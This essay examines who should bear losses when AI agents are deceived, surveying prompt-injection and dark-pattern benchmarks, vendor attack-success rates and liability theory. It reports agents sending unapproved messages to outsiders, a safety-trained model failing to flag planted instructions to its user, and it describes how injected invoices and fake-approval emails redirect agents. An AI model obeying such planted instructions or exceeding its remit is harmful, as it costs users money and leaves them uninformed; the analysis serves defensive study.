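# Who is responsible when AI agents meet deceptive environments: agent builders or users

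## Deceptive environments and the parties who deal with them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as browsing, paying or sending messages, rather than only answering. A user might have one compare prices and buy a pair of shoes, or read a company's inbox and pay the bills. The agent has to read web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, some of whom write them to deceive. When the deception works and money is lost, the user, the company that built the agent, or a firm between them may bear the loss. The rules for deciding who bears it are unsettled.

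The word "agent" has no fixed definition either. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, suggests a working definition in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*: a system that uses outside tools to pursue a goal for a user. Its examples include assistants that run code and connect to other services, agents that browse the open web, and coding agents that work inside a programmer's own environment.

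### How an agent reads and acts

An agent works in a loop. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), a test of web agents on copies of six sites including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn, describes one turn. The agent receives an observation containing the user's task, the session history, the list of open tabs, the current address and some rendering of the page. The agent's model returns a browser action, such as clicking a button. The browser performs the action, and the changed page goes into the next observation.

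The user's request and a stranger's web page reach the model as one stream of text. The surrounding software labels the parts, and developers train models to obey the user's part and only read the rest. But the labels work poorly. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the speaker by how a passage sounds, even when its label names someone else.

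*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection, the planting of instructions in what an agent reads, with an older weakness. In SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Databases handle commands and stored values differently, so programmers can prevent this by passing along the visitor's text in a form that the database will never execute. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a fix of that kind.

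The verdict concerns the model, but a builder can also restrict the agent from outside the model. David C recommends this, for example by denying powerful tools to an agent that reads emails from strangers. But restrictions make agents less useful, and an agent that cannot make payments is no use to a business that wants its invoices paid. Some residual risk therefore remains, meaning harm that gets through after all reasonable defences are in place. If builders could reduce it to zero, every successful attack would be evidence that the builder had been careless, which would mostly settle who should pay.

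### What counts as an adversarial environment

An adversarial environment is anything an agent reads or acts on that a third party has prepared to deceive the agent or its user. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, describe the extreme version, a "fake world" of poisoned search results and invented references around an agent that cannot check them independently. They also point out that deferring to outside sources makes a model less likely to invent facts but leaves it vulnerable to anyone who controls those sources. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls the whole web an adversarial environment. That is a fair warning to engineers, but it is too broad for assigning blame, since most pages were not prepared to deceive anyone.

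Three kinds of adversarial environment matter here: hidden instructions, misleading interfaces and false content.

Prompt injection is text planted in a page, email or file that the agent takes as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* emphasizes the role of a third party, someone who is neither the user nor the AI. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means giving someone a plausible reason to do the wrong thing.

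An invoice makes a good test case because it is so ordinary. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary published on 2 December 2026 by the London security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical microbusiness whose agent settles routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent follows them and transfers the money. The owner clicked no malicious link and did not personally approve the payment. Even if the owner had opened the invoice, they would probably have seen nothing odd.

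A dark pattern is an interface designed to lead people into choices they did not intend, such as one with a paid extra already ticked. It can mislead an agent without containing any instructions to it. An agent that books a flight without unticking the insurance box buys the insurance, just as a hurried person would. The deceiver is often an ordinary company that can be found and can pay, so it is far easier to claim against than an anonymous fraudster. The kinds of deception can also overlap, and Anthropic's filters for its browser agent scan for commands in deceptive interface elements as well as in hidden text and manipulated images.

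False content is untrue material, such as a fake shop or a page of invented reviews. The British shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026. The retailer Next bought it, and the brand's own website went offline. Fraudsters then put up copycat sites to catch customers still searching for it. In June, as RUSI recounts, the scam-checking service Ask Silver reported that ChatGPT was including some of those copies in its answers to shopping questions. Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026) adds that Ask Silver found imitations of a second retailer, Dunelm, among ChatGPT's sources. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports November tests in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all still showed shoppers risky sites in 4 to 15 percent of answers.

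In the Russell & Bromley case, ChatGPT only gave an answer, and a shopper still had to visit the site and type in card details, so the case is a borderline example of an agent. But an agent that does the buying could be deceived in the same way. A perfect filter for planted commands would have caught the invoice but not the fake shop, because a system that recommends a fake shop is following its user's instruction and is mistaken about whether the shop is real.

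The definition excludes cases where an agent misreads an honest page, say by taking a monthly price for a yearly one. The user can lose just as much, but nobody tried to deceive the agent, so fewer parties are involved in the dispute over blame. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as accidental harm, separate from attacks. In practice, deception and accident can be hard to tell apart, since a confusing checkout page may be a dark pattern or just bad design, and the agent's record of its clicks will look the same either way.

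The other related category is misuse, where the user is the wrongdoer and the agent is the tool, as when a criminal uses an agent to break into other people's systems. The Frontier Model Forum also excludes misuse from agent security. It does include "direct" prompt injection, in which the user types the malicious text, but for liability that case belongs with misuse because the user is also the deceiver.

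### The parties

Between the person who sets the trap and the person who gave the agent its task there can be four others. Starting from the trap:

1. The attacker prepares the deceptive page, email or file.
2. The site or platform host carries it. The host is often honest. *It's a TRAP!* used copies of well-known platforms because they have so many places where any member can write something: reviews, comments, posts, profiles.
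3. The model developer trained the underlying AI model, and with it the agent's basic tendency to obey or ignore what it reads.
4. The agent builder designs the agent product and sells or offers it, and decides what tools it has and when it must stop and ask.
5. The payment provider, a bank or card company, moves the money. It sees the payee and the amount, and usually not the invoice or the agent's instructions.
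6. The user, a person or a business, gives the agent its task and its access.

One company can hold two of these roles. OpenAI, for example, both trained the models behind ChatGPT and built the product. The roles are still worth separating because good work in one does not make up for bad work in another. Anthropic describes an agent's behaviour as the product of four layers: the model, the harness (the software that runs the model in its loop), the tools and the environment. A well-trained model in a badly configured harness remains vulnerable to attack. A small firm that buys a model and connects it to a payments account has made decisions that the model developer never saw.

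The Frontier Model Forum lists the parties that share the work of securing agents: developers, deployers, suppliers of tools and harnesses, third parties such as merchants and host sites, and users. Its members are model developers, so they have an interest in how widely that work is shared. The list doesn't mention banks, although in the invoice case the bank is the last party that could stop the payment. Banks have noticed their position, and RUSI notes that Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan warned in October 2026 about "rogue agents" and urged customers to understand the risks of a "liability transfer".

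### Why the attacker rarely pays

The attacker is the most to blame and would ideally repay everything. The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 gives some idea of how far repayment falls short, even when the victim is rich and the police act quickly.

Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, sets out the account Binance gave on 3 November. In June an engineer on the wallet team clicked a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the machine and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned who did what on the team. In September they approached a second engineer with a fake job, held two interviews, and had the engineer download an "assignment" containing malware onto a work computer. On 20 October the attackers used that computer to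 reach an internal AI tool, and used the tool to compromise the machines of two more employees, including the engineer from June. Nine days later they used those machines and a stolen credential to drain Binance's wallets in about four minutes.

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. According to *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, the FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea rejected the accusation. Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, reports that cryptocurrency platforms froze $2.7 billion of the money and that the US Justice Department obtained court authority to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of the frozen funds. Two weeks after the theft, the largest of its kind, about 57 percent of the money was still out of reach and the thieves were still laundering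 it, even though federal investigators had been involved from the start. One case does not establish a general recovery rate, but the owner of a microbusiness who has lost £900 to a doctored invoice can expect much less help than Binance had, and may know nothing about the fraudster except an account number.

According to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*, Binance announced on 12 November that it had replaced all the stolen assets, so its customers did not bear the loss.

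Nothing in Binance's account suggests that planted text deceived the AI tool involved in the theft. The attackers reached the tool from an employee's hijacked computer, which looks more like misuse of an employee's access than prompt injection. The fake recruiter and the fake download deceived people. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the use of the victim's own AI, and that every other step was conventional. This matters for responsibility because Binance deployed the tool, controlled access to it and had its own staff use it, so the builder and user were in effect the same firm, whoever supplied the underlying model.

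### Three questions in one word

People who ask who is responsible for a deceived agent may be asking who should prevent the harm, who should decide what to do when something looks wrong, or who should bear the loss. Prevention happens in advance, through design, settings and permissions. The decision comes when the problem appears. For example, a familiar supplier's invoice may arrive with unfamiliar bank details, and somebody has to pay it, hold it or call the supplier. The loss comes afterwards, as a refund, a lawsuit or money missing from the accounts.

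For Binance, all three questions had the same answer, so it had no other party to dispute responsibility with. In the invoice case, the answers can differ. The builder looks best placed to prevent the harm, since the owner cannot see hidden text and did not design the software that reads it. The owner may be best placed to decide, because the owner knows the supplier and can call to ask whether the account has changed. That holds only if the agent stops and asks in a form the owner will read. The Frontier Model Forum worries about approval steps that users click through, which create an illusion of oversight. The loss might fall on neither the builder nor the owner if the law makes the bank refund the payment.

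Who should prevent harm and who should pay for it are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. The Frontier Model Forum means prevention when it calls agent security a "shared responsibility", whereas RUSI asks who should bear the financial loss. A user may well have a part in prevention, by limiting what the agent can reach, but it doesn't follow that the user should pay when those limits fail. The answers do affect each other, because a party that expects to pay has a reason to prevent harm, but that link needs its own argument.

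The copycat shops show how much can depend on the middle question. Trevor West, whose company Podqi ran the November tests that Landymore describes, advises shoppers always to verify a source before entering card details. On that view, the chatbot suggests shops and the shopper decides. RUSI's commentary argues that people use an assistant to sift information for them, so they place some trust in its recommendations whether or not the system has earned it. An assistant has done little of its job if the shopper still has to check every shop from scratch. Without those checks, the judgement about which shops are real shifts to the company that built the assistant, and it shifts further when the assistant can also pay.

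## How well agents and users detect deception

Blaming someone for missing a deception only makes sense if they could have spotted it. The clearest evidence on how well people and agents spot deception concerns dark patterns, because both can attempt the same task on the same page.

### Dark patterns

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 web tasks, each containing a dark pattern. Of these, 600 used generated websites and 100 used saved copies of real sites. A typical task is to buy a bouquet for under $30 on a page with premium shipping already selected. A careful shopper can always avoid the pattern and still finish the task. The study counted a pattern as effective whenever the agent triggered it, even if the agent also chose the right item. With the patterns removed from the generated tasks, agents succeeded at least 98 percent of the time, so the patterns caused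 the failures.

The six agents, which ran on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, fell for the dark patterns in 60 to 79 percent of attempts on the generated sites and 55 to 71 percent on the real ones. The paper's abstract gives the figure as "over 70%", but only one agent exceeded 70 percent on the real sites. The team also gave 200 people the same instructions, without mentioning dark patterns. They fell for 31 percent of the patterns on the generated sites and 33 percent on the real ones.

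The gap varies a great deal with the kind of pattern. These are the rates on the generated sites:

| Pattern | Example | Agents, lowest to highest | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | A paid extra already in the basket | 50.0–86.2% | 54.5% |
| Urgency | A countdown timer | 50.0–87.5% | 22.7% |
| Misdirection | A confusingly worded question | 47.4–65.6% | 23.3% |
| Social proof | Invented reviews or viewer counts | 60.0–94.1% | 17.7% |
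| Obstruction | A cancellation that takes many steps | 85.7–100% | 44.0% |
| Forced action | An account the shopper does not need | 45.5–72.2% | 33.8% |

People are much better than agents at ignoring claims of popularity. But people fell for sneaking, such as a pre-ticked insurance box on a flight booking, more than half the time, and the best agent did slightly better. A user whose agent misses such a box is probably wrong to complain that any human would have noticed it.

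Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *SusBench*, found a smaller gap between people and agents in how well they avoided dark patterns. They used a browser extension to insert dark patterns into 55 live consumer websites, wrote 313 tasks around them, and tested five agents and 29 people. Most of the people did not realise that the researchers had added anything. Both groups avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time. Both avoided some of the more blatant patterns, including guilt-inducing wording and fake social proof, over 85 percent of the time.

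The two studies therefore disagree about social proof, which was among the most effective patterns against DECEPTICON's agents. This may be partly because some DECEPTICON tasks are open-ended. An agent that has to buy "the best" air fryer needs some reason to prefer one, and a false claim of popularity provides it. The studies agree that the pre-ticked box is hard for everyone.

People also differ in how easily they are deceived, which averages don't show. Guo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which less educated people were more likely to sign up for unwanted services, and in which false urgency worked especially well on older shoppers.

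In two of their three comparisons, Cuvin and colleagues found that deceptive patterns worked more often on agents with larger models or more room to reason. Across four sizes of the Qwen-2.5-VL model, the patterns' success rate rose from 38.5 percent for the smallest to 73.7 percent for the largest. It also rose from 37.6 to 71.2 percent when Gemini 2.5 Flash had more room to reason before acting. With little room, Gemini dismissed a pop-up for an air fryer as marketing and bought a different one. With more, it closed the same pop-up but later recalled it as a possible sign of a worthwhile product, and bought the advertised air fryer. More reasoning made OpenAI's o3 neither better nor worse at resisting the patterns.

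The evidence that capable agents are easily deceived is weaker than it first appears. The smallest Qwen model finished only 11.7 percent of its tasks, and an agent that fails early in a task may never reach the trap. GPT-5 also did better than the older GPT-4o. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date.

The team tested two defences. Explaining dark patterns in the agent's standing instructions reduced the patterns' success by 12 percent on average. Having a second model inspect each page and point out the suspicious element reduced it by 28.6 percent, and the share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 23.4 to 58.3 percent. Most of the remaining failures came from bad reasoning. An agent can recognise a trick and still fall for it. For example, one agent called a double-negative question about data sharing deceptive, worked out correctly what it meant,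 and then chose the wrong answer.

### Prompt injections and their victims

Tests of prompt injection usually measure only agents, because people cannot obey hidden text they never see. Most tests report only the overall share of attacks that work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead sorted attacks by victim in *Who Pays the Price?*.

The StakeBench benchmark simulates an online shop in which the attacker controls only what an ordinary reviewer or seller could. Its 264 cases include harms to the user, such as an unwanted purchase or a leaked address, harms to other sellers, such as a malicious cancellation, and a few harms to the platform itself. The researchers paired two browser-agent programs, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, with either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran every case three times on each pairing.

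Injections planted in the shop's content succeeded in 42 to 69 percent of runs, depending on the pairing. Attacks on sellers worked most often, at 57 to 60 percent, while attacks on users worked about half the time. Wang and colleagues counted every attack on a user or seller as also harming the platform, for instance by bypassing its permission rules.

The attacks on users were also hard to notice, because they disrupted the user's task in only about 19 percent of runs, compared with 35 to 39 percent for attacks on sellers. An agent might buy the headphones its user asked for but also leak the user's address, and a user who checks only that the headphones arrived would see nothing wrong. Attacks that steered a purchase worked about 30 percent of the time when the attacker's product was a different kind of thing from what the user wanted, and 71 to 79 percent of the time when it was the same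 kind, which a user is less likely to notice.

StakeBench's results are also relevant to dividing responsibility between the model developer and the agent builder. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the attackers' success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser and by less than one point in BrowserUse. A builder therefore cannot learn how safe its product is by testing the model alone. Wang and colleagues covered only one shop and did not evaluate added defences, so their rates are weak evidence about a well-protected product.

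### Rates for the newest models

Developers report much lower rates in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, includes a test by the security company Gray Swan, which used 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they had worked against many models. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 percent of the time. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 9.2 percent of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from any other company, and between 24 and 53 percent of the time against most of the rest.

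Fable 5.1 was weakest when it operated a computer through the screen, as a person does. The rate at 15 attempts was 4.1 percent for this kind of work, against 0.3 percent for coding. In February the technology news site VentureBeat reported a much wider gap for Claude Opus 4.6. That model withstood 200 attempts in a coding test, but 200 attempts through a graphical interface broke it 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

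Rates also depend on the test. When Claude Opus 5 came out, The Decoder, another technology news site, reported the model's rate on Gray Swan's benchmark as 2.0 percent at 15 attempts. Anthropic's September card gives the same model's rate as 4.8 percent on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but also describes Opus 5.5 as more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

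Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed list of known attacks can give false reassurance. For coding agents, Gray Swan therefore trained an attacking program on 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the new models. Against Fable 5.1, 9.3 percent of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic's probes, which inspect incoming content for planted instructions before the model acts on it, cut this to 2.1 percent of attempts and 18 scenarios. A company's newest flagship is not always its safest model, since attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in only five scenarios with the probes on.

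For agents that browse the web, The Decoder reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack across 129 scenarios. Anthropic notes in the September card that its browser test attacks still work on recent models without additional safeguards. Those safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. In an older browser test, Anthropic found that they cut the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 percent. Without them, the rates for the four models tested ranged from 8.0 to 13.8 percent.

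Other developers have published less. VentureBeat's comparison of the main developers as of June 2026 found that OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks through connectors, which link a model to services such as email, and that Google gave no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October score for the model's resistance to instructions planted in outside content. PromptArmor, a security vendor, says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only one known to have recorded a successful attack on Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon. This suggests that the model is robust, but PromptArmor has a product to sell and its statement gives no attack success rate.

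### What a low rate means over many attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. OpenAI's 97.13 percent leaves a failure rate of 2.87 percent. If that is the chance that one attempt works, the chance of at least one success is 25 percent over 10 attempts and 95 percent over 100.

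In practice the success rate grows more slowly than the formula predicts, because some scenarios break quickly and others resist however often the attacker tries. With the probes on, the formula predicts that 200 attempts would break 98 percent of Fable 5.1's coding scenarios, but Gray Swan's attacker broke 45 percent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate against Opus 4.5 of 4.7 percent for one attempt and 63 percent for 100, where the formula predicts 99 percent. The formula is best treated as an upper limit for an attacker who repeats attempts without learning from them.

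For a builder, the number of users matters as much as the number of attempts. Gray Swan's fixed attacks succeeded in five of 7,124 runs against Fable 5.1, or about 0.07 percent. If a million users' agents each met one attack of that strength, about 700 agents would obey it. Those 700 might not be spread evenly across attacks. Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. The builder can estimate the total loss in advance, even though each user's loss looks like bad luck to that user.

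### What laboratory tasks leave out

The tests put a trap in every task, but most real pages contain no planted instructions, so these rates don't measure how likely an agent is to lose its user's money in ordinary use. However, Cuvin and colleagues cite surveys that found dark patterns on most of the websites and apps examined.

Test conditions can also favour the attacker. Gray Swan's attacking program practised on the same scenarios it was later tested on. Real attackers rarely know how their target is set up, and each attempt makes detection more likely.

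Other conditions make agents look safer than they are. In one StakeBench comparison, attacks succeeded 71 percent of the time when the agent started from the shop's home page and 97 percent when it started at the planted text. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to agents that failed before they reached the planted text. As agents get better at long tasks, they will reach more planted text, so the number of successful attacks could rise even if agents' resistance stayed the same.

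DECEPTICON's human participants shopped on copied or invented sites, where a mistaken purchase cost them nothing, so their results may not reflect how well people detect deception when shopping for real. People might be more careful with their own money, or less careful when tired.

DECEPTICON, SusBench and StakeBench do not test agents on fake shops. In each benchmark, the shop is what it appears to be, and the deception concerns something on its pages. An agent could score perfectly on all three and still pay a fake shop imitating Russell & Bromley.

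### Whether the weakness is permanent

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre doubts a complete fix will come, because models do not firmly separate instructions from data. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that even a perfect separation would not fully solve the problem.

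In one example, an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. A filter for planted commands will miss the statement about approval because it is a factual claim, not a command. An agent that disregards all such claims will refuse refunds that the head did approve, but if it believes them, it will pay anyone who claims to have approval.

The argument draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, the norms of a setting determine whether a flow of information is appropriate. These norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared. For example, a patient's test results may properly go to a doctor but not to an employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions.

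If an agent cannot verify some of the facts that make an action appropriate, and an attacker can imitate the honest case so closely that the agent observes exactly the same thing in both, the agent must act with the same probability, q, in both cases. The attacker then succeeds with probability q, and the agent refuses an honest sender with probability 1 − q. These are the only two ways the agent can fail, and reducing one increases the other. If the builder makes the agent cautious enough to stop nine in ten of these attacks, it will also refuse nine in ten of the honest requests that look identical.

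The proof is valid, but it applies only where the agent cannot tell the cases apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that they have not shown such cases will always exist, because that depends on what the agent can check. In the invoice example, an honest supplier that has changed banks and a fraudster might send identical emails. A human bookkeeper with only the email could not tell them apart either, and would call the supplier. The theorem therefore applies to any person or machine that has to act on an unverified message.

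Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that attackers can invent endless contexts, while each check covers only some of them. This is a good reason to doubt any general defense, but an agent needs to verify only the claims that a high-stakes action depends on, and an action such as paying a new account is fairly easy to identify.

Their experiments show that current agents are far from doing this. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write and revise emails aimed at an assistant that had permission to read email but not to send it. Unrevised emails got the assistant to send a reply 0.67 percent of the time. With repeated revision, the attack succeeded in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios, and the best emails, unchanged, also worked 63 percent of the time on GPT-5.4. Many of the emails falsely claimed that the user had already approved the action. This is a serious weakness, but an assistant could catch many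 such claims by checking the user's real messages, so the results are stronger evidence that checks are missing than that detection is impossible.

Training against injections can also backfire. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared a Llama model with SecAlign, a version trained to resist planted instructions. When an email claimed authority that the user had not given, the ordinary model replied 54 percent of the time and SecAlign 88 percent. Two Meta filters detected such emails little better than chance, but the test was hard because the filters were given only the email and not what the user had authorised.

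The two arguments that this weakness is permanent call for different remedies. A new kind of model that kept instructions and data separate would answer David C's objection, but the refund email would still deceive it. Neither argument rules out very low attack success rates, such as Opus 5's zero in 129 browser scenarios. Builders cannot promise that no attack will succeed, but some can still be much more careful than others.

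### The user as a safeguard

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest asking the user as one check. The available measurements give only a rough idea of how well that would work, because the people in DECEPTICON and SusBench did the tasks themselves. A person supervising an agent may see only a request for approval or a final summary, rather than every page they would see if they were shopping themselves.

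GPT-5 fell for fake social proof 89 percent of the time, and DECEPTICON's human shoppers did 18 percent of the time. Under the generous assumptions that a supervisor notices as much as those shoppers and makes mistakes independently of the agent, both would miss it about 16 percent of the time. For sneaking, the rates were 62.5 and 54.5 percent, so both would miss it about 34 percent of the time. The sneaking figure could well be higher in practice, and a human check less useful, because SusBench found that preselected options are hard for both people and agents.

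A supervisor also depends on what the agent reports. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked two models to summarise emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed any of the planted instructions, but the ordinary Llama model flagged 90 percent of them, while SecAlign flagged only 55 percent. A SecAlign user would not be told about almost half of the attempts and might keep trusting the people who sent them.

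Users may also click through approval requests, as the Frontier Model Forum fears. The default permission mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now uses a classifier to block potentially dangerous actions, alongside the probes that inspect incoming content. An attack has to get past both, and neither depends on the user being alert.

Users seem to help more by setting limits beforehand. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, which involved no attacker, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a permitted task and also to send an outsider a message that nobody had approved. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65 percent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user had stated that external messages needed sign-off, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12 percent and the other two models never sent it.

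Agents also did better after a run of the user's ordinary requests had shown them what the job involved. Sonnet 4.6 then carried out 7 percent of requests outside its remit, compared with 30 percent with no history. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36 to 25 percent. An agent may be most vulnerable when it is new, which is also when its user knows least about how it fails.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that people usually delegate in casual, ambiguous language. The owner of the microbusiness could tell the agent never to pay into a changed bank account without approval, but would have to think of that rule before the first doctored invoice arrived. The builder has seen problems with many more invoices and could build the rule into the agent from the start.

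## Who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost

Whether the builder is responsible for the loss depends partly on whether it could have built in a rule about changed bank details. It also depends on how much the builder and the user would each have to spend on prevention, and how much loss that would prevent. Lawyers and economists developed a theory for this comparison by thinking about car crashes and workplace injuries.

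### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, set out the theory of the cheapest cost avoider in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. The cheapest cost avoider is the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest total cost. If that party has to pay for the harm, it will prevent it whenever prevention is cheaper than paying, and it can choose the method itself. *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (Posner, 2005) quotes Calabresi as taking it as an axiom that the main purpose of accident law is to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them.

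*Neologisms Revisited* (Calabresi, 2005) lists four ways to reach the lowest total cost. The state can forbid the dangerous conduct, or courts can make careless people pay for the harm. The law can also put the loss on the cheapest cost avoider. If nobody knows who that is, the law can put the loss on the "best briber", the party best placed to find the cheapest cost avoider and pay them to act. Forbidding conduct requires the most knowledge, and finding the best briber requires the least. In theory all four could work equally well, so the choice depends on the facts.

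The "best briber", the party that can most easily pay or contract with others to prevent a harm, may matter a good deal for agents. A builder can sign a contract with a payment company to hold suspicious transfers, but the owner of a microbusiness cannot. So if it is unclear whether the builder or the bank could stop doctored invoices more cheaply, there is some reason to start by holding the builder responsible. The argument is weaker for web pages, because no builder can negotiate with every site its agents visit.

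The economist Mario Rizzo doubts that anyone knows enough to make these comparisons. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises his argument that technology changes too unpredictably and social cost has no objective measure, so courts should hold whoever caused the harm liable, however reasonably they behaved. Rizzo has a point about change, since attack success rates from 2025 are already out of date. But his rule still requires a court to decide who caused the loss, which is exactly what is disputed when a fraudster's email deceives a builder's agent working in a user's account.

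### The Hand formula

Courts that hold people liable for carelessness need a test of how much care was enough. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a sunken barge.

In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the lines on some barges moored in New York harbour, and six of them broke loose. One, the Anna C, hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the previous evening, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge lost its cargo of flour and sank.

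Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. When a precaution removes only part of the risk, its cost should be compared with the expected loss it would prevent.

Hand applied the formula to the injured party, the barge's owner. An attendant could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, so the owner could recover for all of the collision damage. But an attendant could have called for help, so the owner bore a third of the damage from the sinking. The tug's owner and the company that had hired the tug each bore another third.

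The same division could work for a deceived agent. Suppose an agent pays a fraudster every month instead of the real supplier. The user could hardly have stopped the first payment. By the third payment, the supplier has probably sent reminders, and a user who ignored them looks more like the absent attendant. But Hand also wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and he did not demand constant attendance.

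Markovits points out in *Tort-Related Risk Costs and the Hand Formula for Negligence* that the formula is based only on the average loss, not on how widely losses vary. A small business may well prefer paying a certain £2 a year to a small chance of losing £900, even if the risk costs less on average.

### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 users each face a 0.2 percent chance a year of losing £900 to a doctored invoice. Each user's expected loss is £1.80 a year. About 200 users a year lose £900 each, or £180,000 in total.

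The builder could add a check on new bank details for £60,000 a year, which would stop 80 percent of the losses. If every user checked payments personally instead, that would stop 90 percent and take each user a few minutes a year, valued at £3. In the last row of the table, we assume that the two checks fail independently.

| Who checks | Cost of checking | Loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
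| Nobody | £0 | £180,000 | £180,000 |
| The builder | £60,000 | £36,000 | £96,000 |
| Every user | £300,000 | £18,000 | £318,000 |
| Both | £360,000 | £3,600 | £363,600 |

The builder is the cheapest cost avoider, even though users are better at catching fraud, because checking by users costs more than the fraud. The Hand formula leads to the same conclusion. The builder would be careless not to spend £60,000 to prevent £144,000 of losses, while a user can sensibly decline to spend £3 to prevent £1.62 of expected loss.

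The result depends on the numbers. Users could prevent the harm more cheaply than the builder if checking cost them less than 78p a year. If the builder's £60,000 is a fixed cost, its check pays for itself only if it has about 42,000 users or more. A builder with 10,000 users would spend £60,000 to prevent £14,400 of losses.

So far the example has ignored false alarms, when the check holds up an honest payment. These can also be an affront to the user's right to choose, but the time they waste can be enough to reverse the result. Suppose the agents make 5 million payments a year and each false alarm wastes £2 worth of a user's time. If the check wrongly stops 0.5 percent of payments, the 25,000 false alarms cost £50,000. This brings the full cost of the check to £110,000, still less than the £144,000 it saves. At 1 percent, the false alarms cost £100,000 and the full cost is £160,000, so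 users and builder together would be better off without the check. The check breaks even at 0.84 percent.

The builder may not notice when it passes that point, because the users' wasted time costs it nothing directly. A builder that had to refund every loss would run the check at a 1 percent alarm rate, since it would spend £60,000 to save £144,000 in refunds. Only the fear of losing annoyed customers would deter it. A builder that owed no refunds would have little reason to install the check.

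The check also relies on users to respond properly to its alarms. At the 0.5 percent rate, each user would see a false alarm only about once every four years, so they would hardly wear users down. But only about one alarm in 157 would be genuine, so a user who assumed an alarm was a mistake would nearly always be right. If users approved about a quarter of the fraudulent payments the check flagged, it would no longer save more than it costs.

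### When both sides can take care

A rule that makes the builder pay for all the harm gives users less reason to be careful. Shavell (1980) analysed this problem in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, using a mathematical model in which courts make no mistakes and lawsuits cost nothing.

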